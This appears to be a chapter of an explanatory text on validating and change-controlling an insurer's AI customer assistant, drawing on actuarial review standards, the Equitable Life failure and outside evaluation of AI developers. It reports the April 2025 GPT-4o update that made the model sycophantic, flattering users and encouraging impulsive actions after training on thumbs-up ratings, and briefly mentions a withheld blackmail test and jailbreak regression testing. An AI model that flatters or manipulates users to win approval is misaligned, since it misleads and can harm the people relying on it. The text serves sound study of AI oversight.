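Separate departments do not help if the findings go to the wrong person. In one of the FRC's examples, a practitioner finds that a new stress-testing model has no independent validation and recommends that the chief finance officer fix this. The finance officer is responsible for the model's risks but also sponsored its development, so has reasons both to have it validated and to put it into use quickly.

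The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Suppose a junior analyst in the insurer's risk department finds the 36 cases in which the assistant promised cover after testers had removed the clause. If the project manager can set her report aside and launch the assistant anyway, the analyst has the expertise and independence but not the standing. The Federal Reserve rightly adds that a validation's quality depends on its rigour rather than on the organisation chart, but even a rigorous report has to reach somebody who can stop the launch.

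One reviewer may not have all the expertise a review needs. In another FRC example, an insurer is considering a neural network for its reserves, and the practitioner asks for two reviews, one by a reserving expert and one by a machine learning expert. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 per cent of serious faults. If they miss faults independently, 9 per cent get past both, but if they have the same training and miss the same faults, 30 per cent do. For the assistant, the best pair would be a claims specialist and someone who knows how language models fail.

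### The failure of Equitable Life

Equitable Life, the world's oldest life insurer owned by its policyholders, showed British actuaries what happens without such checks. Many of its pension policies guaranteed a minimum rate for turning savings into an annuity. Suppose a customer had £100,000, including a final bonus of £40,000, and a guaranteed rate of 10 per cent when the market rate was 7 per cent. The customer should have received £10,000 a year instead of £7,000. But Equitable cut the final bonus of customers who used the guarantee. This customer's bonus would fall to £10,000, leaving £70,000, which at 10 per cent would pay the same £7,000 a year.

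In 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against this practice. Equitable closed to new business that December and cut the value of its policies in July 2001. The government asked Lord Penrose, a judge, to find out what had gone wrong, and published his *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* in March 2004.

A Treasury minister summarised Penrose's findings in Parliament (Hansard, 2004). The ruling cost about £1.5 billion, which should not have brought down an insurer with £32 billion, but Equitable had weakened itself by awarding bonuses that its assets could not support. Roy Ranson was its appointed actuary, responsible for valuing its liabilities and keeping the board informed. From 1991 to 1997 he was also its chief executive, so he would have had to warn the board about his own management. Penrose found that the outside directors depended on Ranson so completely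 that they had almost no influence over the actuarial management.

Important documents were also missing from the regulators' files. Christopher Headdon, a later appointed actuary, wrote a side letter to a reinsurance contract, recording that the contract would end if Equitable claimed more than £100 million. The regulators did not know about the letter, and would have given the contract less weight if they had. A reviewer who saw only the main contract would also have given it too much weight.

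The minister had some incentive to stress the company's failings over the regulators', although Penrose did call the regulatory failures secondary. Ann Abraham, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, later criticised the regulators for approving Ranson's dual role in June 1991 and then failing for six years to consider using their powers to end it (Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Findings of fact*).

Penrose also noted that the actuarial bodies had taken no disciplinary action over Equitable's methods, as Investment Week reported in *Penrose says stronger regulatory regime could not prevent another Equitable Life*. He inferred that the profession considered the methods acceptable, and warned that it "could happen again". An independent actuary might therefore have approved them too. Independent review cannot make up for a weak standard, and a reviewer of the insurer's assistant has even less of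 an agreed standard to apply.

### What the Morris Review said about actuaries reviewing actuaries

The government then asked Sir Derek Morris to investigate the whole profession. The *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (HM Treasury, 2005) found no reason to doubt that most actuaries were skilled and dedicated, but other people had rarely scrutinised their work. Professional norms discouraged actuaries from criticising one another, and Penrose had found a conduct standard that prevented them from criticising a fellow appointed actuary. Many clients were unable to scrutinise the advice they received, and a significant proportion admitted that they neither did so nor asked anyone else to.

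The profession had about 4,500 fully qualified practising members. In a group that small, a reviewer may well expect to one day work with or for the person under review.

Morris distinguished auditors from peer reviewers. An auditor must be independent and gives an opinion that outsiders can read, but concentrates on what is material to the accounts. A peer reviewer checks whether an actuary has followed professional standards, usually in private, and may work for the same firm as the actuary. Morris argued that formal peer review could work only if the reviewer could report breaches to the profession or a regulator.

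The Association of British Insurers opposed compulsory peer review because it would dilute the board's responsibility for getting good advice. This worry is reasonable because directors who see a second signature may ask fewer questions. But Equitable's directors had that responsibility and could not exercise it. By the end of 2004, the regulator had brought life insurers' long-term liabilities within the scope of the audit and required the auditor to consult an actuary independent of the insurer.

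Morris concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to restore public confidence, and that a dedicated state regulator would cost too much for such a small profession. He recommended that the FRC oversee the profession and that a new board within the FRC set its technical standards. This is why the FRC, rather than the actuaries' own institute, issues TAS 100. The FRC's Professional Oversight Board (2006) was following up his recommendations by December 2006.

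### Documents that let another expert judge the work

The Actuarial Standards Board has a simple test for documentation. If an actuary prepares it, another actuary qualified in the same field should be able to assess whether the work was reasonable. The second actuary need not agree with the result, and the public need not be able to follow it. For the chain ladder, the file would contain the table of payments, the two growth factors, the reasons for choosing them and a note about the new claims staff. A colleague could recalculate the £4.65 million in a few minutes and spend the rest of the morning arguing about the factor of 1.5. (The board is also revising its separate standard on communications, ASOP No. 41. Its third draft expands the discussion of disclosures and was open for comment until 1 June 2026.)

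The International Actuarial Association's *Documentation of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) lists what such a file might contain for AI. The paper is educational, and the association recommends more detail for riskier models. Much of the information about the assistant would have to come from the supplier:

| Subject | What to record | Who has it for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
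| Data | Sources, owners, storage, period covered, cleaning, gaps, biases, limits on use and legal compliance | The insurer has the policy wording and transcripts, the supplier has the training text |
| Development | Purpose, scope, type of model, reasons for choosing it and its settings, training, performance measures, stress and sensitivity tests, methods of interpretation, any independent validation, limitations, ethical issues, planned improvements, and who made and authorised each change | The insurer has its own tests, instructions and tools, the supplier has the rest |
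| Deployment and maintenance | Technical set-up, tests before launch, monitoring, triggers for review, feedback, escalation, updates and sign-offs | Mostly the insurer |
| User guide | Intended uses, how to run the model and interpret its output, common problems and where to get help | The insurer, though few customers would read one |
| Other disclosures | Risks of misuse, privacy, security, findings of risk managers and internal auditors, references and sample inputs with their outputs | Both |

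A file could have an entry under every heading and still fail the American test. For example, the performance entry might read "accuracy: 94 per cent", but another tester would need the 200 questions, the assistant's replies and the claims handlers' marks to judge whether that figure was fair. The sample outputs should also include some of the 36 false promises, because otherwise the project team will naturally choose replies that make the assistant look good.

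### What system cards leave out

A system card resembles this kind of file, but the developer writes it for the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged the main weakness when he wrote that although the company's cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

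STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses part of this problem. It initially covers tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers report what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions, so that outsiders can judge the test's rigour. This aim is close to the actuarial test for documentation.

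Anthropic's October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 meets part of such a standard. Anthropic withheld the full results of a blackmail test, which STREAM does not currently cover, but STREAM's questions are still useful here. A reader learns from the card what the test was about and why Anthropic distrusted it, but cannot check whether the results justified leaving them out. The card therefore does not meet the documentation requirement for that test, even though the stated reason is sensible.

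A more recent report, from August 2026, had an outside reviewer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the report's section on the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit evaluator, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The actuarial test requires that another expert be able to judge the work, and METR could because it had seen a private version of the report and other unpublished data. The insurer has only the public version, so it is much less able to assess the work.

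The supplier does not know the insurer's policy, so even a better model card could not show how often the model describes cover that the policy does not provide. The insurer has to write that part of the file itself.

### Who reviews language models now

METR got its wider access through an arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The company was also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consultancy. Under a rule like Article 241, Anthropic would have to consider Accenture's fees and any other business between the two firms.

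Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can redact their evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning.

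Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they had to audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

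His point about authority is the most convincing. METR has the expertise, and it later disagreed with Anthropic in public, which suggests some independence. It has little standing in the Federal Reserve's sense, though, because it can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a release. His point about staff is harder to judge. In 2005 Britain's financial regulator employed 26 actuaries, including trainees, to help supervise the country's insurers, so six people for one company is not obviously few, although insurers did not bring out a new model every month or two.

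The state pays the staff of government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, so a developer cannot threaten their income, but the institutes still need access to the models. Internal teams usually see more than outside reviewers but can publish less. The insurer's risk department could read every conversation the assistant has, but its report would go to the board and perhaps no further.

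### Proposals to make outside review compulsory

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on governments to require every leading developer to accept embedded evaluators, who would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Banks cannot remove those supervisors, so the comparison would hold only if a law gave evaluators their access.

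In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced development.

Existing promises are weaker. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. If each company can choose its evaluator and decide what to show it, the pledge is little stronger than the "may consider" wording that applies to American actuaries.

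Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Amodei's company is ahead in the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Morris's answer for actuaries would fit here too, with the experts continuing to do the technical work while a public body oversees them.

It is less clear whether evaluators should need a licence. Licensing could stop developers from meeting a legal duty to have an evaluator by choosing the least demanding one, but it could also protect the few existing organisations from competition. Morris weighed the same problem when he considered which jobs the law should reserve for actuaries. He kept the reserved roles in life insurance and pensions because only actuaries then had the skill to value long-term liabilities, but he saw no reason for a permanent monopoly if others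 acquired that skill.

### Whether evaluators should become a profession

Actuaries qualify through exams, follow a code of conduct and answer to a disciplinary body. An actuary who signed the statement about the assistant and deliberately left out the 36 false promises could lose the right to practise. An evaluator who did the same might lose clients or their reputation, but would usually have no professional body to answer to.

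Professional discipline is a weak safeguard when it depends on complaints. Penrose criticised the actuaries' disciplinary system for waiting for them, because clients could not recognise bad advice and its effects might take years to appear. Professional Pensions reported that the Accountancy and Actuarial Discipline Board eventually investigated an actuary over audits of Equitable Life. Complaints would be an even poorer guide to bad testing of the assistant, because false denials rarely prompt them.

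There are also good reasons not to copy the whole actuarial profession. An exam needs settled knowledge, but methods for testing language models change every few months. The FRC's example needed two kinds of expert to review one neural network, so no single qualification would cover everything. Morris found that the profession had been too introspective and slow to modernise, which would be a serious fault in people who test a fast-changing technology. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has stressed the need for expertise and repeatable tests as well as access; neither expertise nor repeatable testing requires a closed profession.

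Some of the actuaries' safeguards would work without an exam. Evaluators could disclose their conflicts of interest. The law could require them to report serious dangers to a regulator and protect them when they do. A public body could also inspect a sample of their work each year, as Britain's Audit Inspection Unit did for accountants, instead of waiting for complaints. It should be able to penalise organisations as well as individuals, because a team usually does the testing and its employer sets the deadline.

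### A one-page validation report for the assistant

The insurer has placed the assistant at the very high end of the FRC's risk scale, so the reviewers report to senior management, in this case directly to the board. The report below uses the invented results from earlier sections and adds a few more:

| Part of the report | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Do not launch until the insurer has corrected the missed changes and repeated the test |
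| Model and use | Versions of the model, instructions, search tools and policy wording, with the purpose statement attached |
| Reviewers | A claims specialist and a language model tester from the risk department. Neither helped to build the assistant, reports to anyone who did, or earns a bonus if it launches |
| False promises (limit 1 in 100,000) | Failed. None in 3,000 random questions, which allows a true rate of up to 1 in 1,000, but 36 in 480 after testers removed the clause that gave cover |
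| False denials (limit 1 in 10,000) | Not shown. None in 3,000 questions, but the limit needs at least 30,000 |
| Answers to excluded questions (limit 1 in 1,000) | Passed, narrowly. None in 3,000 |
| Needless handovers (limit 1 in 10) | Passed. 8 per cent |
| Most likely route to disaster | The search tool keeps last year's wording, causing 533 false promises in eight days. Staff must test it on the day of each revision |
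| What the reviewers could not check | The training text, the weights and most of the supplier's own tests |
| Disagreement | The project team says few customers ask about cover they lack. The reviewers reply that one such conversation in 1,000 would still cause 75 false promises a month |
| Conditions after launch | The monitoring plan, with the name of the person who can suspend the assistant |
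| Evidence | Location of every question, reply, judge's verdict and handler's mark, so that another tester can score them again |
| Board's decision | Names, date and, if the board rejects the recommendation, its reasons |

The project team may correct factual errors in a draft but may not edit the recommendation. The entry for disagreement gives the team a fair hearing and lets the directors see an argument that might otherwise have been settled before the meeting. If the directors launch anyway, they must record their reasons beside the 36 failures.

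## Checking a model again after it changes

The validation report covers only what the reviewers tested. If somebody rewrites the assistant's instructions a week after launch, the board will have approved a version that is no longer in use. Actuaries change their models often, and they have procedures for working out what each change did.

### Change control

The FRC defines a change control process as one that allows only authorised changes to a model. The process documents each change, the testing and any material effect on the output, and lets the firm reverse any change. Without this process, somebody could change the growth factor in the reserving spreadsheet from 1.5 to 1.4 and save it. The reserve would fall by £0.66 million, and next year's actuary could not tell whether the new factor was a judgement or a typing error.

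Who must authorise a change depends on how material the model and the change are. For an important model, the FRC suggests setting thresholds in terms of what the model affects, such as a price or a capital requirement. The model's owner can authorise a change without formal approval only if its effect stays below the threshold, both alone and combined with earlier changes.

### Splitting a change in the reserve into steps

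ASOP No. 56, published by the Actuarial Standards Board, lists tests that include reconciling a model's output with earlier runs, allowing for any changes since then in the data, assumptions or formulas. Actuaries usually do this with an analysis of change. They make one change at a time, rerun the model after each, and record how much the result changed.

Suppose the actuary recalculates the reserve of £4.65 million with three changes:

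- **Data.** A clerk had entered a payment of £0.2 million twice, so the total paid for damage in 2025 is £5.8 million instead of £6.0 million.
- **Assumption.** The growth factor for the second year falls from 1.5 to 1.4, because the claims department now pays faster.
- **Method.** For damage in 2025, the actuary stops multiplying payments to date. The new method, known as Bornhuetter-Ferguson, starts from the £9.5 million that the insurer expected these claims to cost when it set its premiums, and reserves the share that is normally still unpaid at this stage.

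With factors of 1.4 and 1.1, that share is 1 − 1 ÷ (1.4 × 1.1), or 35 per cent. The new reserve is £3.33 million for 2025 plus the unchanged £0.75 million for 2024, which makes £4.08 million. The size of each step, in millions of pounds, depends on the order:

| Step | Data, then assumption, then method | Method, then assumption, then data |
|---|---|---|
| Data | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Assumption | −0.64 | −0.41 |
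| Method | +0.20 | −0.16 |
| Total | −0.57 | −0.57 |

In the second order, correcting the data has no effect, because the new method ignores the payments to date for 2025. The effect of the new method also changes sign. Both columns are correct, so the actuary has to state the order and should keep to it from year to year. Otherwise, a finance director could hear that the new method raised the reserve one year and lowered it the next.

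Before any of this, the actuary reruns the old model on the old inputs. If the answer is no longer £4.65 million, something has changed that nobody recorded. The assistant's replies vary between identical runs, so an insurer cannot do exactly the same check on it, but can check whether the assistant's error rate has stayed the same.

Unchanged inputs also need checking. The Actuarial Standards Board asks actuaries who reuse a model to check, where practical, whether inputs carried over from the last run are still appropriate. The growth factor of 1.5 was one such input, and the assistant's instructions are another, because the insurer wrote them to suit the behaviour of one model.

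### Major changes, minor changes and drift

Article 115 of Solvency II (EIOPA, *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models*) requires an insurer with an internal model to have a policy that specifies which changes to the model are major and which are minor. The supervisor must approve major changes in advance. It must also approve the policy and any change to it, since an insurer could otherwise raise the threshold for a major change whenever a planned change came close to it. If validation shows that the model no longer meets the legal requirements, the insurer must change it as soon as possible.

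A threshold can encourage insurers to change their models in small steps. Suppose the policy treats any change of 5 per cent in required capital as major, and the large insurer makes five improvements that each reduce its capital requirement by 2 per cent. No single change is major, but together they cut the requirement from £25.8 million to £23.3 million, a fall of nearly 10 per cent. Supervisors call such a fall "model drift" when risk has not fallen to match. Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), therefore recognises that an accumulation of minor changes can trigger a major one. An insurer should track the total size of its changes as well as their net effect, because a rise of 4 per cent and a fall of 4 per cent nearly cancel out but leave a rather different model.

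The International Actuarial Association distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. If more of an insurer's customers buy heat pumps and ask its AI assistant about them, that is data drift. If the insurer rewrites its exclusion for gradual leaks, the right answer to an old question changes, which is concept drift. Both can make a model perform worse even if nobody changes it, so a firm that refuses all updates still needs to retest.

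### A neural network that updates itself

In Example 8 of the FRC's guidance, an insurer's model control board approves a neural network to replace the chain ladder method for estimating reserves. The practitioner then changes the network so that it adjusts its own parameters as new claims data arrive. This adds a risk because nobody checks the incoming data or validates each change.

The practitioner's answer includes the reports, acceptable ranges and stop triggers that the insurer borrowed for its monitoring plan. The practitioner also records every self-update, so that the insurer can restore an earlier version, and sets out how to return to a version that does not update in use. If an update moves the output beyond set limits, it needs a fuller review or must go through the whole governance process again. According to the guidance, updates may also affect earlier analysis of how the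 model works, so an explanation the board has already accepted may no longer be correct.

The limits need a fixed point of comparison. If each weekly update raises the reserve by 1 per cent and the limit is 5 per cent a week, no update triggers an alarm, but after ten weeks the reserve is 10.5 per cent higher. The insurer should compare each update with both the previous week's version and the last version the board approved.

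The assistant's model does not learn from customers in this way unless its supplier retrains it. However, the supplier may change the model or the software that runs it, and the insurer may not know. Some suppliers let customers stay on a named version until the supplier retires it, but this keeps only the weights unchanged. The FRC's definition assumes that the firm using a model can authorise, record and reverse every change, but here the supplier does much of that, by its own standards. Two developers have published detailed accounts of updates that went wrong.

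### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release:

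| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The experts had not named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether the experts' impressions should outweigh good scores and positive user feedback. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

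The trial was less independent of the training than it looked. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which score the model's responses so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The trial then measured, among other things, how often users gave a thumbs-up, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. The home insurer would make the same mistake if it judged a new version by asking customers whether the reply was helpful, because a customer who had just been promised a new carpet would probably say yes.

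OpenAI had tested the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that they may have caused harm when combined. An actuary would recognise this as an interaction between inputs.

OpenAI handled the reversal better. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It documented the update poorly by the FRC's standard, since it had not announced it in advance and its release notes contained too little detail. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

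### Three faults in the software around a model

In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's customers got worse answers from Claude even though nobody had retrained it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models.

The first bug sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long documents. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Customers whose requests went to a wrong server were likely to be sent there again. The share was lower for customers who bought the model through other companies' cloud services, peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

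The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the reply, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. The third appeared after engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for an error that sometimes dropped the most probable token. They removed it in August after rewriting the code, because they believed the rewrite had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper error, which now sometimes produced completely wrong choices of token, depending on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together.

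Such a fault could reverse an answer the assistant gives. In the earlier washing machine example, the next word was "covered" with probability 0.7, "usually" with 0.2 and "not" with 0.1. If the software drops "covered", the probability of "not" rises from 0.1 to about 0.33.

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting. The company blames noisy tests, and adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Simple arithmetic suggests that the first fault was hard to see at the start. Suppose a tester sends 500 questions a day through the live service, and a wrong server spoils one answer in four. If 0.8 per cent of questions go to a wrong server, that is four questions and one extra bad answer, too few to distinguish from the usual variation. At 16 per cent, it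 is 80 questions and 20 extra bad answers. A test that bypassed the live servers would not have detected the fault, and Anthropic decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. A good change log helps only if people think the change is worth looking up. The Actuarial Standards Board's guidance is useful here because it tells actuaries to take account of changes to a model "or its operating environment".

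### Cases from 2026

Something similar happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again finds three causes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March | 7 April |
| Software meant to clear old reasoning once from an idle session cleared it on every later turn | 26 March | 10 April |
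| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April |

The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. The instruction passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One of these tests showed a 3 per cent drop for two models. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to that prompt. Businesses that reached the models directly, as the home insurer does, were unaffected this time.

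A user, Stella Laurenzo, also analysed 6,852 of her own session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code first (InfoQ (2026)). Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. The insurer also keeps every conversation, so it could check whether its assistant has changed in a similar way, for example by suddenly quoting exclusions less often.

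Developers sometimes stop a new version before release. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check that old faults have not come back. It tried jailbreaks (messages that get a model to break its rules) that testers had found in earlier periods. The insurer should likewise test every new version on its 36 missed changes. Passing would show only that the known faults had gone, so OpenAI was right to add new rounds of attacks.

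### A paired comparison of two versions

When the supplier offers a new version, the insurer can put the same 1,000 prompts to both and compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose this is the result:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 910 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 18 | 42 |

The old version passes 940 prompts and the new one 928, a net fall of 1.2 percentage points. Only the 48 prompts whose result changed can show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 48 would be as likely to go one way as the other. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

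statistic = (newly failing − newly passing)² ÷ (newly failing + newly passing) = (30 − 18)² ÷ 48 = 3.0

The fall is not statistically significant, because the test statistic is below the usual 5 per cent threshold of 3.84. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 8 per cent of the time. Using the same prompts for both versions still makes the test more precise. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, against 1.1 if the insurer had used a separate set of 1,000 prompts for each version.

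The non-significant result does not establish that the new version is no worse. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 0.2, and the same proportions from 1,300 prompts would have been significant. The insurer should decide before the test how large a fall it would accept, and approve the new version only if the interval rules out a larger fall.

The total also doesn't show how much has changed. Forty-eight results differ, whereas repeating the test on one version would change only about eight, judging by the four changes in 480 found earlier. Somebody should therefore read all 48 pairs of replies. Suppose 27 of the 30 new failures are needless handovers, but the other three are false promises of cover. If the model made false promises at the insurer's limit of one in 100,000, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any in a random set of 1,000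 prompts. Three are therefore enough to reject the new version, whatever McNemar's statistic is.

### What the insurer can still isolate

An analysis of change works on the reserve because the actuary can change the growth factor and keep everything else fixed. Retraining a language model can change billions of weights at once, and no identifiable group of them corresponds to the new reward signal or the new training text. Nobody can therefore isolate the effect of the new data by applying only part of the difference between two versions.

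The developer can come closer to a reconciliation by training extra versions, each with some of the changes. But the changes may interact, as OpenAI suspected its own did, so the developer would have to try them in combination. Three changes make eight combinations and ten make 1,024, each needing its own training run. The insurer cannot train these versions and sees only the old version and the new one.

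It can still separate the model from everything around it. Suppose it rewrites the instructions to suit the new version, then runs the 1,000 prompts on all four combinations:

| Failures in 1,000 | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 58 |
| New model | 72 | 50 |

The new model adds 12 failures with the old instructions but removes eight with the new ones. The first comparison tested it with instructions written for its predecessor, so the insurer nearly rejected it for the wrong reason. As with the reserve, the effect of each step depends on the order in which the steps are taken. The three false promises would still rule out the new version unless the rewritten instructions had also stopped them.

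The same method works for anything the insurer can hold still or swap, and its change policy can follow from that:

| What changes | Check before customers see it | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Full validation, including all four combinations if the instructions change too | The old version, until the supplier retires it |
| Instructions | Paired comparison, however short the edit | A saved copy |
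| Search or lookup tool | Paired comparison, then a run with the tool switched off | The previous release of the tool |
| Policy wording | Claims handlers revise the right answers, then test every question affected | None, because the old wording no longer applies |
| Supplier's servers and software | Often none, so the insurer sends fixed questions through its live website every day | Only the supplier can reverse it |

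Under this policy, only the insurer's own small changes to the web page's layout or opening hours would count as minor. That is stricter than most actuaries would be with a spreadsheet, but an instruction only a couple of sentences long lowered Claude Code's scores.

The contract with the supplier matters as much as the tests. The insurer should ask for notice of changes to both the model and the serving software, and for enough time with both versions to validate the new one before the supplier retires the old one. If the old version is already gone when the new one fails validation, the insurer will have to send customers back to the menu of prewritten answers.
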